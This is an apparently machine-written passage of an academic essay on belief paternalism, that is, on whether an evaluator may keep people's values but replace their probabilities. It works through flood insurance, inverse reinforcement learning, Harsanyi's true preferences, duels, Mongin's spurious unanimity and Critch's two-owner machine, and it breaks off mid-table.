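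Another method is to pay her for accuracy. Under one common scoring rule, if she states a probability r for a dry summer, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it is dry and 1 − r² if it is wet. Someone who values money equally in both states and doesn't mind risk does best by stating her true credence. But a farmer whose credence is 80%, and who values money four times as much in a wet summer, does best by stating 50%, the same misleading figure that the bets produced. She lowers her answer to receive more in a wet summer, when the money matters more to her. Keeping the payments small makes her attitude to risk almost irrelevant but doesn't remove this distortion, because even a small sum is worth four times as much to her in a wet summer.

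The evaluator could instead give her information, leave the contracts as they are, and see whether she changes her mind, but knowing how strong the evidence is would not be enough to tell which explanation is true. Suppose she sees a weather pattern that is four times as common before wet summers as before dry ones. If she follows Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising credences, her credence in a dry summer falls from 50% to 20% on the first explanation and from 80% to 50% on the second. She switches to B in both cases. The evidence multiplies her odds by the same factor on either explanation, so the products still match.

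Information helps if it brings her credence to a known figure. If she fully accepts a forecast of 60%, she will keep A on the first explanation and switch to B on the second. For this to work, the forecast must change only what she expects, not how much she would need the money. She must also believe it, which is a serious limitation, because someone who rejects the evaluator's probability does not reveal her utilities this way. The evaluator could use the utilities of people who accepted the forecast, but only by assuming that the sceptics want the same things.

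People's efforts to bring about an outcome are another source of evidence, which Drèze was the first to explore. The owner of the river house might show how much she dreads a flood by how much she spends on a barrier. But such evidence can't help with Mr Smith or anyone else who is just waiting to see what happens.

### Machines that infer goals

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to make machines learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain a person's behaviour. Many of these programs assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. If a commuter walks to a closed station because she thinks it is open, such a program may infer that she enjoys visiting closed stations.

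Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to allow for such errors in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their program inferred an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from its movements around a simple grid. Like human judges, it attributed some odd choices to false beliefs and others to strong temptations. But a few actions often fitted several sets of preferences.

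Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separated beliefs from goals by estimating beliefs first. Their program estimated how people thought the controls worked from their actions in tasks with known goals. It could then use those estimates to infer what someone was trying to do in a new task. When twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, the estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. To help a player, the program estimated where she expected her action to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there. It kept her goal but replaced her beliefs about the controls, as a belief paternalist would.

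Reddy and colleagues found that it was usually too difficult to learn the right beliefs without knowing people's goals in the training tasks. Even when the goals were known, a single task was not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain anything a player did. So they used several tasks and assumed that people's beliefs were not too far from the truth.

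Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any goal is compatible with any behaviour if we assume nothing about how well people pursue their goals. Without such an assumption, even someone who knew what the farmer would do in every situation could not rule out that she wants to go bankrupt and pursues that goal very badly.

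Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. One of the simplest explanations is that a person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. A sensible account of her goals and abilities is also hardly simpler than its reverse, in which she wants the opposite and reliably picks the worst means to it. They conclude that we need assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation cannot supply, although their argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Belief paternalists already make one such assumption, that people maximise expected utility given their beliefs. It rules out the explanation that the farmer is trying to go bankrupt, but both explanations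 in the table satisfy it.

More recent work examines which extra assumptions or data are enough. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone judging short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She prefers a clip in which it moves left, because she wrongly thinks a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, near the treasure. A program that assumes she knows the layout will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead explain her choice by the rewards within the clip plus her estimate of what will follow. They prove that this recovers her goals even if her beliefs are false, provided her preferences between clips match her preferences between the futures she imagines for them. Like Karni's questions, the clips show her some of the facts, so her beliefs affect only the rest.

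Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the problem across economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. By their count, a model with ten situations and two possible actions has 211 unknown quantities, while a complete record of behaviour supplies only 10 known ones. Economists often close the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but this would leave a belief paternalist nothing to correct. Assuming that we know what people want is safer, where that is plausible. Rawat and Rust cite a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that they wanted only to win the game.

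People may also change their beliefs while we observe them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the goals of someone still learning how to achieve them. It proves that some methods are guaranteed to work in some of these settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when beliefs and goals remain partly unknown. Similarly, under every explanation that fits the farmer's choices, A is better for her whenever the evaluator's odds of a dry summer are more than 0.6 times her own. If his credence is 60%, his odds are 1.5, so A is better unless her credence is above about 71%. He only needs to know whether it is above that figure, and a rough answer to a direct question may be enough.

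## Reasons to use more accurate probabilities for one person

Suppose the hydrologist has found out what the owner of the river house wants, and the square-root utilities are right. He and she now disagree only about the chance of a flood, and only her interests are at stake. The main case for using his probability is an argument about her welfare:

1. What matters in valuing a person's prospects is how well her life will go.
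2. Her preferences among prospects are good evidence of that only if the beliefs behind them are sound.
3. If they are not, combining her wants with sounder beliefs gives a better estimate.
4. So an evaluator with more accurate probabilities should use them.

### Preferences as evidence

Even someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what you want can accept the starting point. The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want to actually have money, success and love, and would not settle for an illusion of having them. Similarly, the owner wants to keep her savings. If the river rises, a low estimate of the flood risk gives her nothing she wants except some peace of mind.

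The claim that preferences are evidence of well-being, rather than what it consists in, comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions for treating someone's choices as evidence of her well-being: she has true beliefs about her alternatives, she is a competent judge of what is good for her, and she is choosing for her own benefit. The vegetarian who wrongly thought the mince pie contained meat fails the first condition, though she may meet the other two.

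Hersch doubts that this gives preferences any special standing. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, to tell when people are good judges of their interests. But platitudes can also support other evidence, such as life-satisfaction surveys, and Hausman's account doesn't cover cases where surveys and preferences favour different policies. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) similarly argues that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. These objections apply to using the owner's utilities. They leave the argument for better probabilities largely intact, because an evaluator who wanted to predict the owner's answers to a life-satisfaction survey would also need to know how likely her house was to flood.

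A more serious problem is that correcting one mistaken belief can make an estimate worse if the person has another that offsets it. Suppose the chance of a flood really is 15%, but the owner has never heard of a relief fund that would leave an uninsured victim with 64 instead of 25. Going uninsured then has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 = 9.7, with a certainty equivalent of about 94, so she is right to refuse a policy that would leave her with 88. She refuses it because she underestimates the chance of a flood, which offsets her ignorance of the fund. A hydrologist who corrected her probability but also didn't know about the fund would recommend insurance, leaving her worse off by about 6,100. An evaluator can therefore safely claim that sounder beliefs give a better estimate only after checking the other beliefs that affect her choice.

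### Harsanyi's true preferences

Harsanyi built a similar idea into his account of utilitarianism. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he makes a person's own wants and preferences the final test of what is good for her, a principle he calls preference autonomy. But he distinguishes her manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour and may rest on factual errors, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thinks only true preferences should count towards social welfare.

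Harsanyi's later essay gives a medical example. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but B would do nothing for him and medicine A is the best treatment. Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A, since Ron would ask for it if he knew the medical facts. Ron still sets the goal, which is presumably to get well.

True preferences involve more than belief paternalism does, because they also correct for careless reasoning and strong emotion. They are also hard to identify. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reports several philosophers' objections to the idea of a fully informed self. Don Loeb argues that this self might be so different from the real person that it is hard to see why its wishes should matter. Connie Rosati adds that the real person might not accept the informed self as an authority. Fumagalli responds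 by defending a weaker requirement, that preferences rest on accurate information and considered judgement but not necessarily on complete information. How much a person needs to know can depend on the choice.

The hydrologist changes even less, only a single number. If the owner thought the chance of a flood was 15%, she would be much the same person and would probably care about the same things. The Jehovah's Witness might change more if she came to think that God permits transfusions. Harsanyi's idea is therefore easiest to apply to facts that affect only how someone gets what she wants, and much harder to apply to beliefs that shape what she wants.

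Hausman agrees with Harsanyi about the problem but doubts his solution. Hausman (2012), *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. Hausman (2018), *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, also calls it hopeless to base public policy on "true" preferences, because officials could never find out what they are. He thinks officials in fact rely on a folk theory of well-being, made up of rough generalisations such as that health usually matters more than sweets. The theory may be wrong about a particular person on a particular day. For example, Hausman imagines Mortimer, who has just lost his job and may really need the chocolate cake.

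A folk theory is enough for the hydrologist to know that losing most of your savings is bad, but he needs this owner's utilities to calculate that she should insure above 12.4% and not below. Hausman's doubts therefore apply more strongly to officials who know only averages than to an adviser who has talked to her at length.

### Goods that consumers do not ask for

Governments often provide goods in quantities that people would not buy for themselves. In 1959 the economist Richard Musgrave called these merit goods, and gave school lunches, housing for the poor and health care as examples. They were a problem for economists who wanted to judge policy by people's own preferences. Charles McLure argued in 1968 that merit goods had no place in a theory based on those preferences.

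*The normative problem of merit goods in perspective* (Desmarais-Tremblay 2016) describes a proposal Agnar Sandmo made in 1983. He suggested that a planner could maximise welfare using people's own tastes but the planner's probabilities, on the assumption that the planner is better informed. Economists call this approach ex post (Latin for "afterwards") because it considers how people will fare once the uncertainty is over, not how well off they expect to be. Desmarais-Tremblay divides consumer sovereignty into an assumption that people know what is good for them and a principle that only their preferences should count. Sandmo relaxed the assumption but kept the principle, and he thought that respecting tastes was the essence of consumer sovereignty.

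At the owner's 5% probability of a flood, going uninsured is as good as having 95,060 for certain, so she would pay at most about 4,900 for full flood insurance. At the hydrologist's 15%, the same insurance is worth about 14,400 to her. It costs 12,000, so she won't buy it. A government that trusted the hydrologist could still regard it as a merit good without disputing her tastes.

Sandmo's explanation covers only some merit goods. A parent who doesn't pay for school lunches may be short of money and have no false beliefs about lunch. The explanation also requires the planner to have better information about the probabilities than individuals, who may be wrong about them. Blomquist and Micheletto (2005) state this condition in their summary of Sandmo in *Optimal Redistributive Taxation When Government's and Agents' Preferences Differ*. Without this condition, officials could justify providing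 almost any good that people don't want by announcing a suitable probability.

### Why the sums cannot settle it

The hydrologist might try to show that his figure is better by calculating how much the owner would gain from following it. Unfortunately, anyone can do this with any figure. Let a be the option with the highest expected utility at the owner's probabilities p, and b the option with the highest expected utility at the evaluator's probabilities q. Then:

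Value of b at q ≥ value of a at q

Value of a at p ≥ value of b at p

The first line means that choosing with q is at least as good as choosing with p by the evaluator's probabilities. The second means that choosing with p is at least as good as choosing with q by the owner's. Both follow from how we picked a and b, so neither is evidence about the river. In the flood example, b is insuring, which the hydrologist thinks would gain the owner about 2,400, and a is going uninsured, which the owner thinks saves her about 7,100.

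A larger calculated gain is no reason to believe the person who calculated it either. An astrologer who put the chance of a flood at 60% would calculate that going uninsured was worth only 49 to her, so insurance would gain her 39,000. That is sixteen times the gain the hydrologist calculated.

### Keeping score

A record of forecasts and results can show whose probabilities are more accurate, which the sums cannot. Suppose the hydrologist said 15% for each of 100 houses along the river, the owner would have said 5% for each, and 15 of them flooded. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a certain probability happen about that often. On this record, his forecasts are well calibrated and hers are not.

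The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far forecasts are from what happened. A flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0, and the score is the average, over all the houses, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

| | Forecasting 5% | Forecasting 15% |
|---|---|---|
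| 15 houses that flooded | 15 × 0.95² = 13.5375 | 15 × 0.85² = 10.8375 |
| 85 houses that did not | 85 × 0.05² = 0.2125 | 85 × 0.15² = 1.9125 |
| Average over 100 houses | 0.1375 | 0.1275 |

The owner does slightly better on the houses that stayed dry and much worse on the ones that flooded, so the hydrologist wins. The scores have to come from real floods, because each of them would have expected to win if they had compared expected scores beforehand. At her 5%, the owner would have expected only five floods, which would give her a score of 0.0475 and the hydrologist 0.0575.

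How much this record shows depends on where the 100 results came from. If the results were independent, they would favour 15% over 5% by a factor of more than 1,000, which would far outweigh the owner's thirty dry years, which favour her figure by a factor of about 28. But neighbouring houses flood together. One exceptional winter could flood 15 of them even if the usual rate is 5%, so the hydrologist should want results from many years and preferably several rivers.

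The owner's house may also differ from the average house. Suppose 20 of the houses stand on low ground, where 12 flooded, and 80 stand higher up, where 3 did. The hydrologist's 15% is still perfectly calibrated over the whole hundred. But a forecaster who said 60% for the low houses and 3.75% for the others would also be calibrated, and would score about 0.077. If the owner lives higher up, her 5% is closer than the hydrologist's 15% to the rate for houses like hers, and it scores better among those 80 houses, at about 0.036 against 0.049.

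More accurate probabilities don't always lead to better choices. If houses exactly like the owner's flood 12% of the time, the hydrologist's 15% is much closer than her 5% and gives a better estimate of what going uninsured is worth to her. But 12% is just below her break-even point of 12.4%, so she is right to refuse the policy he recommends. Taking his advice would cost her only about 360, because the two options are almost equally good near the break-even point. An evaluator who is slightly wrong about the probability can give the wrong advice, but the advice will seldom be disastrous.

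### When she would accept his figure

The owner might settle the matter herself by adopting the hydrologist's estimate. Given her own estimate of 5%, she thinks insuring is a bad idea, but she could still think it a good idea to follow the hydrologist's estimate, whatever it turns out to be.

Suppose she hasn't heard his estimate yet. She thinks there is a 0.8 probability that he will say 2.5% and a 0.2 probability that he will say 15%, and she would believe him in either case. Her own 5% is the probability-weighted average of these two figures. If he says 2.5%, she will go uninsured, with an expected utility of 9.875. If he says 15%, she will insure, with an expected utility of 9.38. Following his estimate therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9.875 + 0.2 × 9.38, or about 9.776, which is more than the 9.75 she expects from going uninsured whatever he says. The difference is worth about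 500 to her, by her current credences.

So respecting a person's beliefs can be a reason to use someone else's probability, if she would adopt it on hearing it. She would be reasonable to adopt the hydrologist's if the hydrologist has a good record with floods like this one, knows everything relevant that she knows, and has no motive to mislead her, but any of these conditions can fail.

**Private evidence.** She may know something he doesn't, such as that the previous owner dug a deep drain behind the house. Suppose such a drain is four times as common among houses that stay dry as among those that flood. Taking the drain into account lowers his 15% probability of a flood to about 4.2% (the odds fall from 15:85 to 15:340). She should then decline the policy even if she trusts his measurements completely, and he should decline it on her behalf once he knows about the drain.

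**Distrust.** If the hydrologist works for the insurance company, she may think he would say 15% whatever the river was like. His forecast then gives her no information, and she is reasonable to stay at 5%. But if his forecasts have in fact been honest and accurate, her suspicion explains why she rejects his figure without making it less accurate. An evaluator concerned only with her welfare could still use it, but could no longer claim to be doing what she would endorse.

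**He may have no relevant track record.** If the danger comes from a new kind of dam upstream, there are no past failures to test his forecasts against. His success with other forecasts would then be only indirect evidence, as with the exporter's trade treaty, and she could reasonably disagree even after hearing his reasons.

### What counts as accurate

People who call a probability accurate may be comparing it with what actually happens, the objective chance of the event, or the best estimate the evidence supports. They can judge the same insurance policy differently depending on which of these they use.

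| Standard | What the evaluator must know | Verdict on insuring |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Whether the river will flood | A gain of 63 if it floods, a loss of 12 if it does not |
| Objective chance | The real chance of a flood at this house | Better if the chance is above about 12.4% |
| Best estimate | The records and local knowledge now available | A gain of about 2.4 at 15%, a loss of about 7.8 if the drain lowers the estimate to 4.2% |

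Harsanyi's definition of true preferences seems to require knowing the actual outcome. Someone who knew all the relevant facts would know whether the river was going to flood, and would insure only if it was. This causes no trouble in Ron's case, because doctors already know which medicine works. But no evaluator can know in advance whether the river will flood, and the outcome would be a poor standard for judging the decision afterwards. Even if the river stays low and the owner saves 12,000 by refusing the policy, that doesn't show that refusing was wise.

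Using objective chance avoids hindsight, but nobody can observe it directly. The word "objective" is also ambiguous. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that economists use "objective probabilities" for those that everyone shares in situations of risk, such as roulette. They avoid the term because others use it for frequencies. It isn't obvious what the objective chance of a flood would be. It might be the frequency of floods at similar houses, which depends on which houses count as similar, or it might be a physical feature of the river and the weather. If the river and the weather settle in advance whether there will be a flood, the chance is already 0 or 1, so using it is the same as using the true outcome.

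An evaluator can use only the best estimate of the frequency, though records help him judge how close that estimate is likely to be. Harsanyi himself relies on estimates when he discusses the future. He writes that since nobody can really predict it, we have to list the likely scenarios and assign them reasonable probabilities based on the best information available.

The hydrologist's available information includes anything the owner would tell him if he asked, so he can't claim to have the best estimate if he has ignored her drain. He also has to admit how imprecise his estimate is. If the records and her local knowledge are compatible with anything from 8% to 20%, her break-even point of 12.4% lies inside that range. He could still tell her that 5% looks too low, but he would have little basis for saying that she would be better off insured.

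## Shared decisions among people who disagree about the facts

Ex ante Pareto forbids an evaluator to overrule people who all expect, by their own estimates, to be better off with the same option. This might seem to protect everyone's credences at once, but economists and philosophers have found cases in which following the principle looks like a mistake. Some of these cases involve no disagreement about the facts, so they support belief paternalism less than they may seem to.

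### Two children and two medicines

In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. That decision fits ex ante Pareto, which favors an option that is better in expectation for everyone, but it also meant more early deaths from cancers that screening would have caught. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use a simpler case to argue that such an option can still be the wrong choice.

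Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind unless Teresa, a stranger, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both boys. The first would leave each boy with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The second would leave one boy with excellent sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy has an even chance of getting the better result.

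| | If Adam would be lucky | If Bill would be lucky | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 each |
| Gamble | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 each |

Ex ante Pareto favours the gamble, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the sure medicine. If she knew that Adam would be lucky, she ought to choose it, because sparing Bill a severe impairment matters more than giving Adam excellent sight. If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she ought to choose it for Adam's sake. So she already knows that she would choose the sure medicine if she had full information. Their principle of full information is that someone who knows what they would choose if fully informed should choose it now.

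*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) supports similar reasoning by imagining an omniscient being who shares the decision-maker's values. Teresa would follow this being's advice if she could get it. Here she can work out the advice herself, because it would be the same whichever boy was going to be lucky.

Teresa might still defend the gamble by telling each boy that she did the best she could for him with the information she had. A guardian who cared only about Bill and knew no more than she did would have chosen it too. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that such a guardian approves only because he knows too little. Suppose Teresa had known that Adam would be lucky, while Bill's guardian still thought the chances were even. She could hardly justify the gamble to Bill by citing his guardian's approval. Nor could she if she could have learned this without effort or expense but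 hadn't. In the original case she can't find out, but she knows that one of two fully informed guardians would object, and that she would side with him.

A defender of the gamble can answer that ignorance matters morally. Teresa sacrifices one boy for the other if she knows who will lose, but gives both the same favourable chance if nobody knows. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this view. If an equal chance makes an unequal result less unfair, Teresa should compare two impaired boys with one sighted boy and one severely impaired boy who had a fair chance of excellent sight. She might then prefer the gamble, but she would prefer it whichever boy was lucky, so she would still follow their principle.

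Their conclusion also depends on how much equality matters. The boys' utilities add up to 1.65 under the gamble and 1.6 under the sure medicine, so someone who only added utilities would choose the gamble even with full information. Fleurbaey's method shows how strong the preference for equality has to be. For each state, the evaluator finds the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution, then averages those levels across states. The sure medicine scores 0.8. If the evaluator uses the geometric mean of 1 and 0.65, which penalises inequality mildly, the gamble scores 0.806 and ranks above the sure medicine. The harmonic mean penalises inequality more heavily and gives the gamble 0.788, so the sure medicine ranks higher.

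### Why the children's case leaves beliefs alone

Everyone in the story agrees that each boy has an even chance, so Teresa does not replace anyone's credence. She disagrees with the guardians about whether to judge the medicines by each boy's expected benefit or by how the two boys will end up.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve stress that the argument also does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the gamble if she knew he would be lucky and the sure medicine if she knew he wouldn't. She cannot infer which she would choose with full information, so their principle gives her no guidance, and they don't object to her following ex ante Pareto. The hydrologist therefore cannot use this argument against the owner of the river house.

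The same is true of several people who will all have the same outcome. Suppose the gamble would leave both boys with excellent sight or both with a severe impairment. Fleurbaey's method then values it at 0.825 however much the evaluator dislikes inequality, because the boys will be equally well off either way. He designed the method to have this feature. Under some other egalitarian methods, Teresa would choose the sure medicine even here, which imposes more caution than the boys' own utilities call for. Fleurbaey doubts that a concern about inequality can justify that kind of paternalism when no inequality could arise.

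Teresa's reasoning would still hold if the guardians disagreed about the facts. If each were 80% sure that his own boy would be lucky, each would expect 0.93 from the gamble. Teresa would still prefer the sure medicine whichever boy was lucky, so she could set aside both guardians' credences without having one of her own, whereas a belief paternalist needs one. In most decisions no option is best in every state, so an evaluator needs probabilities. Fleurbaey simply assumes that the evaluator uses his own best estimate for everyone. This is belief paternalism when people hold other credences, and his arguments about inequality do not support this part of his method.

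Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve used children in their example so that respect for autonomy would not complicate it, but they tentatively extend their conclusion to adults. They doubt that deferring to a poorly informed preference promotes a person's autonomy. The medicine also belongs to Teresa, so her decision about how to use it doesn't interfere with a choice that Adam or Bill has a right to make. They make an exception when both men have asked the decision-maker to pursue their expected interests. Doctors who advise women about mammograms may be in that position, but the Task Force also has a public duty to those who end up worst off. It could, for instance, favour moving money from other services to make screening more accurate, even if each woman lost slightly in expectation.

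### A duel that both men want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example that depends on disagreement about the facts. Two men plan to fight a duel, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing (and dying), and 0 to not fighting. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1. Both therefore prefer fighting to not fighting, and the duel is better by the ex ante Pareto principle.

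But the two men cannot both be right. If the first man wins with probability p, his expected utility is p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5. The second man wins with probability 1 − p, so his expected utility is (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p. These sum to −4 for any value of p.

| First man's chance of winning | First man expects | Second man expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 85% | 0.1 | −4.1 | −4 |
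| 95% | 0.7 | −4.7 | −4 |

The total assumes that we can add one man's utility to the other's. Someone who rejects such sums can still see that the duel is good for a man only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and that the two men can't both have such a chance. An evaluator can see this without knowing who is the better shot. Economists have built welfare tests for speculative trades on the same observation, without judging whose beliefs are right.

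So the evaluator's claim about the duel is more secure than the hydrologist's claim about the flood, but less specific. The evaluator knows that at least one duelist is wrong about his own prospects, but she doesn't know which.

Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it. They leave open whether it should take place. The men may still have a right to fight, just as the owner of the river house may have a right to go uninsured.

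### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Philippe Mongin used the term spurious unanimity for this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for different reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a small, poor country whose people all want a bridge to their richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to flood the country with foreign goods and end a way of life they consider backward. The other expects it to bring a little convenience without changing that way of life, which they treasure. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin thinks the organisation should not use their agreement to justify the funding.

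His argument is about an observer who judges on behalf of a group:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them.
4. So if their reasons conflict, their agreement does not oblige the observer to accept the option.

The third claim keeps the observer from imposing her own values, but it also leaves her no way to decide between the two groups. Mongin accepts this, and says that the groups' agreement does not commit her to opposing the bridge either.

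This problem can arise even when everyone is rational. Each group in the bridge example and each duellist can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Mongin attributes the problem to differences in people's reasons across the group, so Quong's complaint about a low opinion of other people's reasoning doesn't apply to an observer who refuses to follow the group.

Mongin also finds spurious unanimity where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics want the old way of life destroyed and dislike the convenience for the poor. Sentimentalists have the opposite preferences, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. This extension is less convincing. Different reasons seem to undermine an agreement when they include incompatible predictions, and much less clearly when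 they are only different tastes. Suppose a couple move to the coast because she loves the sea and tolerates the quiet, while he loves the quiet and tolerates the sea. Both can get what they expected and be glad they moved, whereas the duellists can't both get what they expect.

### Combining a group's beliefs and values

A general result in welfare economics underlies such examples. Suppose that two people and a planner who acts for them each satisfy Savage's axioms, so that the planner has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. Suppose also that the planner prefers whatever both people prefer, a condition called ex ante Pareto. In Mongin and Pivato's version, if the two people have different utilities and rank at least one pair of prospects alike, they must have identical probabilities. If people disagree about both facts and values, a planner who wants to combine their beliefs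 and their values separately therefore has to give up ex ante Pareto.

Many economists would give up the principle. Mongin and Pivato report a standard objection that it gives people the final say on facts as well as values. A planner has to take people's utilities as given, since they are neither correct nor incorrect, but can check their probabilities against the evidence.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest applying the principle only to choices in which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that if a planner follows this restricted version, his probabilities must be a weighted average of the group's probabilities, and his utilities a weighted sum of theirs. In the duel, one man gives the first duellist an 85% chance of winning and the other gives him 15%. With equal weights the average is 50%, and the planner expects a utility of −2 for each man. The average depends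 on both men's credences, but the planner values each man's prospects with a probability that man does not hold. This is belief paternalism towards both men, using the group's probabilities instead of an expert's.

Even when people agree on a probability, relying on it can be a mistake if they have different information. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers, and Clara and David both start with credences of 49% for the left drawer, 2% for the middle and 49% for the right. Clara then learns that the key is not in the right drawer, and David learns that it is not in the left. Clara is now 96% sure that it is in the left drawer, and David is 96% sure that it is in the right. They can bet that the key is in one of the outer drawers or bet that it is in the middle, for the same prize. Both prefer the first bet and give it a 96% chance of winning. The restricted principle requires a planner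 to endorse that bet, even though Clara's and David's information together shows that the key is in the middle.

Mongin and Pivato use an example with this structure against Gilboa and colleagues. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle would know enough to pool their private information. For instance, Clara gives the right drawer no chance, which reveals that she has ruled it out. Mongin shows in a similar example that the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's estimates and revise their own. Clara and David would both change their minds if they talked, so the planner could respect their beliefs and still reject the bet they now prefer. The duellists' disagreement is harder to resolve this way, since each may already know exactly how confident the other is.

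A planner who accepts people's values but substitutes better probabilities faces a problem that Mongin and Pivato credit to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. An outcome in one description is a prospect in a more detailed one. A duellist may give winning a utility of 1 because he expects the town to admire him afterwards. If the town is more likely to hang him for murder, a planner who corrects only the duellist's chance of winning leaves another false belief in the duellist's utilities. The planner could describe the outcomes more fully and correct that belief too, but the fuller description will contain further uncertainties. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which the planner's verdict reverses repeatedly as he adds detail. In practice he has to stop adding detail at some point, and he should say which of people's beliefs he has left uncorrected.

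### A machine with two owners

The opposite response is to keep ex ante Pareto and give up a single set of probabilities for the group. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what this would mean for a machine that acts for two owners with different beliefs, such as a couple with a household robot or two countries that share a very powerful AI system.

A policy specifies what the machine will do after anything it might observe. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both owners, when each of them judges by their own credences. Critch assumes that the machine can also choose between policies at random. He then shows that every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum, for some weights w₁ and w₂:

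w₁ × (first owner's expected utility) + w₂ × (second owner's expected utility)

The weights say how much each owner's interests count at the start. To see how they change, write P₁(o) for the first owner's credence that the machine will observe o, and E₁(o) for her expected utility if it does. Her overall expected utility is the sum over all o of P₁(o) × E₁(o), and the second owner's has the same form. Putting both into the weighted sum gives:

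Sum over all o of [w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(o)]

The machine can decide separately what to do after each observation, so it maximises the whole sum by maximising each bracket. After observing o, it therefore acts as though the owners' weights were w₁ × P₁(o) and w₂ × P₂(o). The owner who thought the observation more likely gains weight relative to the other.

Suppose Ada and Ben have neighbouring fields and share an automatic pump that gives each of them a weight of 0.5. Ada's credence in rain tonight is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.3. If it rains, Ada's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.05 and 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7. Suppose it rains and the pump has time to drain only one field. Draining Ada's would be worth 10 to her, and draining Ben's would be worth 20 to him. With equal weights, the pump would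 drain Ben's field. With weights of 3 to 1, draining Ada's field counts for 3 × 10 = 30 and draining Ben's for 1 × 20 = 20, so the pump drains Ada's.

The arithmetic follows Bayes's rule, which would also raise the odds that Ada has the better model of the weather from 1:1 to 3:1. Here, though, it changes how much her interests count. The pump still uses Ben's credences to evaluate what is good for him, but gives his interests less weight. If the owners disagreed in the same way about ten nights and it rained on all of them, Ada's interests would count about 59,000 times as much as his.

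Critch's example shows why both owners might agree to such terms. Alice and Bob's robot will either split a cake or give it all to one of them. A whole cake has a utility of 30 for whoever gets it, half has 20, and none has 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can match this for both of them. With equal weights, for example, the robot would always split the cake.

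By any common probability, though, the bet has a total expected utility of 30, and sharing has 40.

| | At each owner's own credences | At a common 50% chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the colour | 27 each | 15 each |
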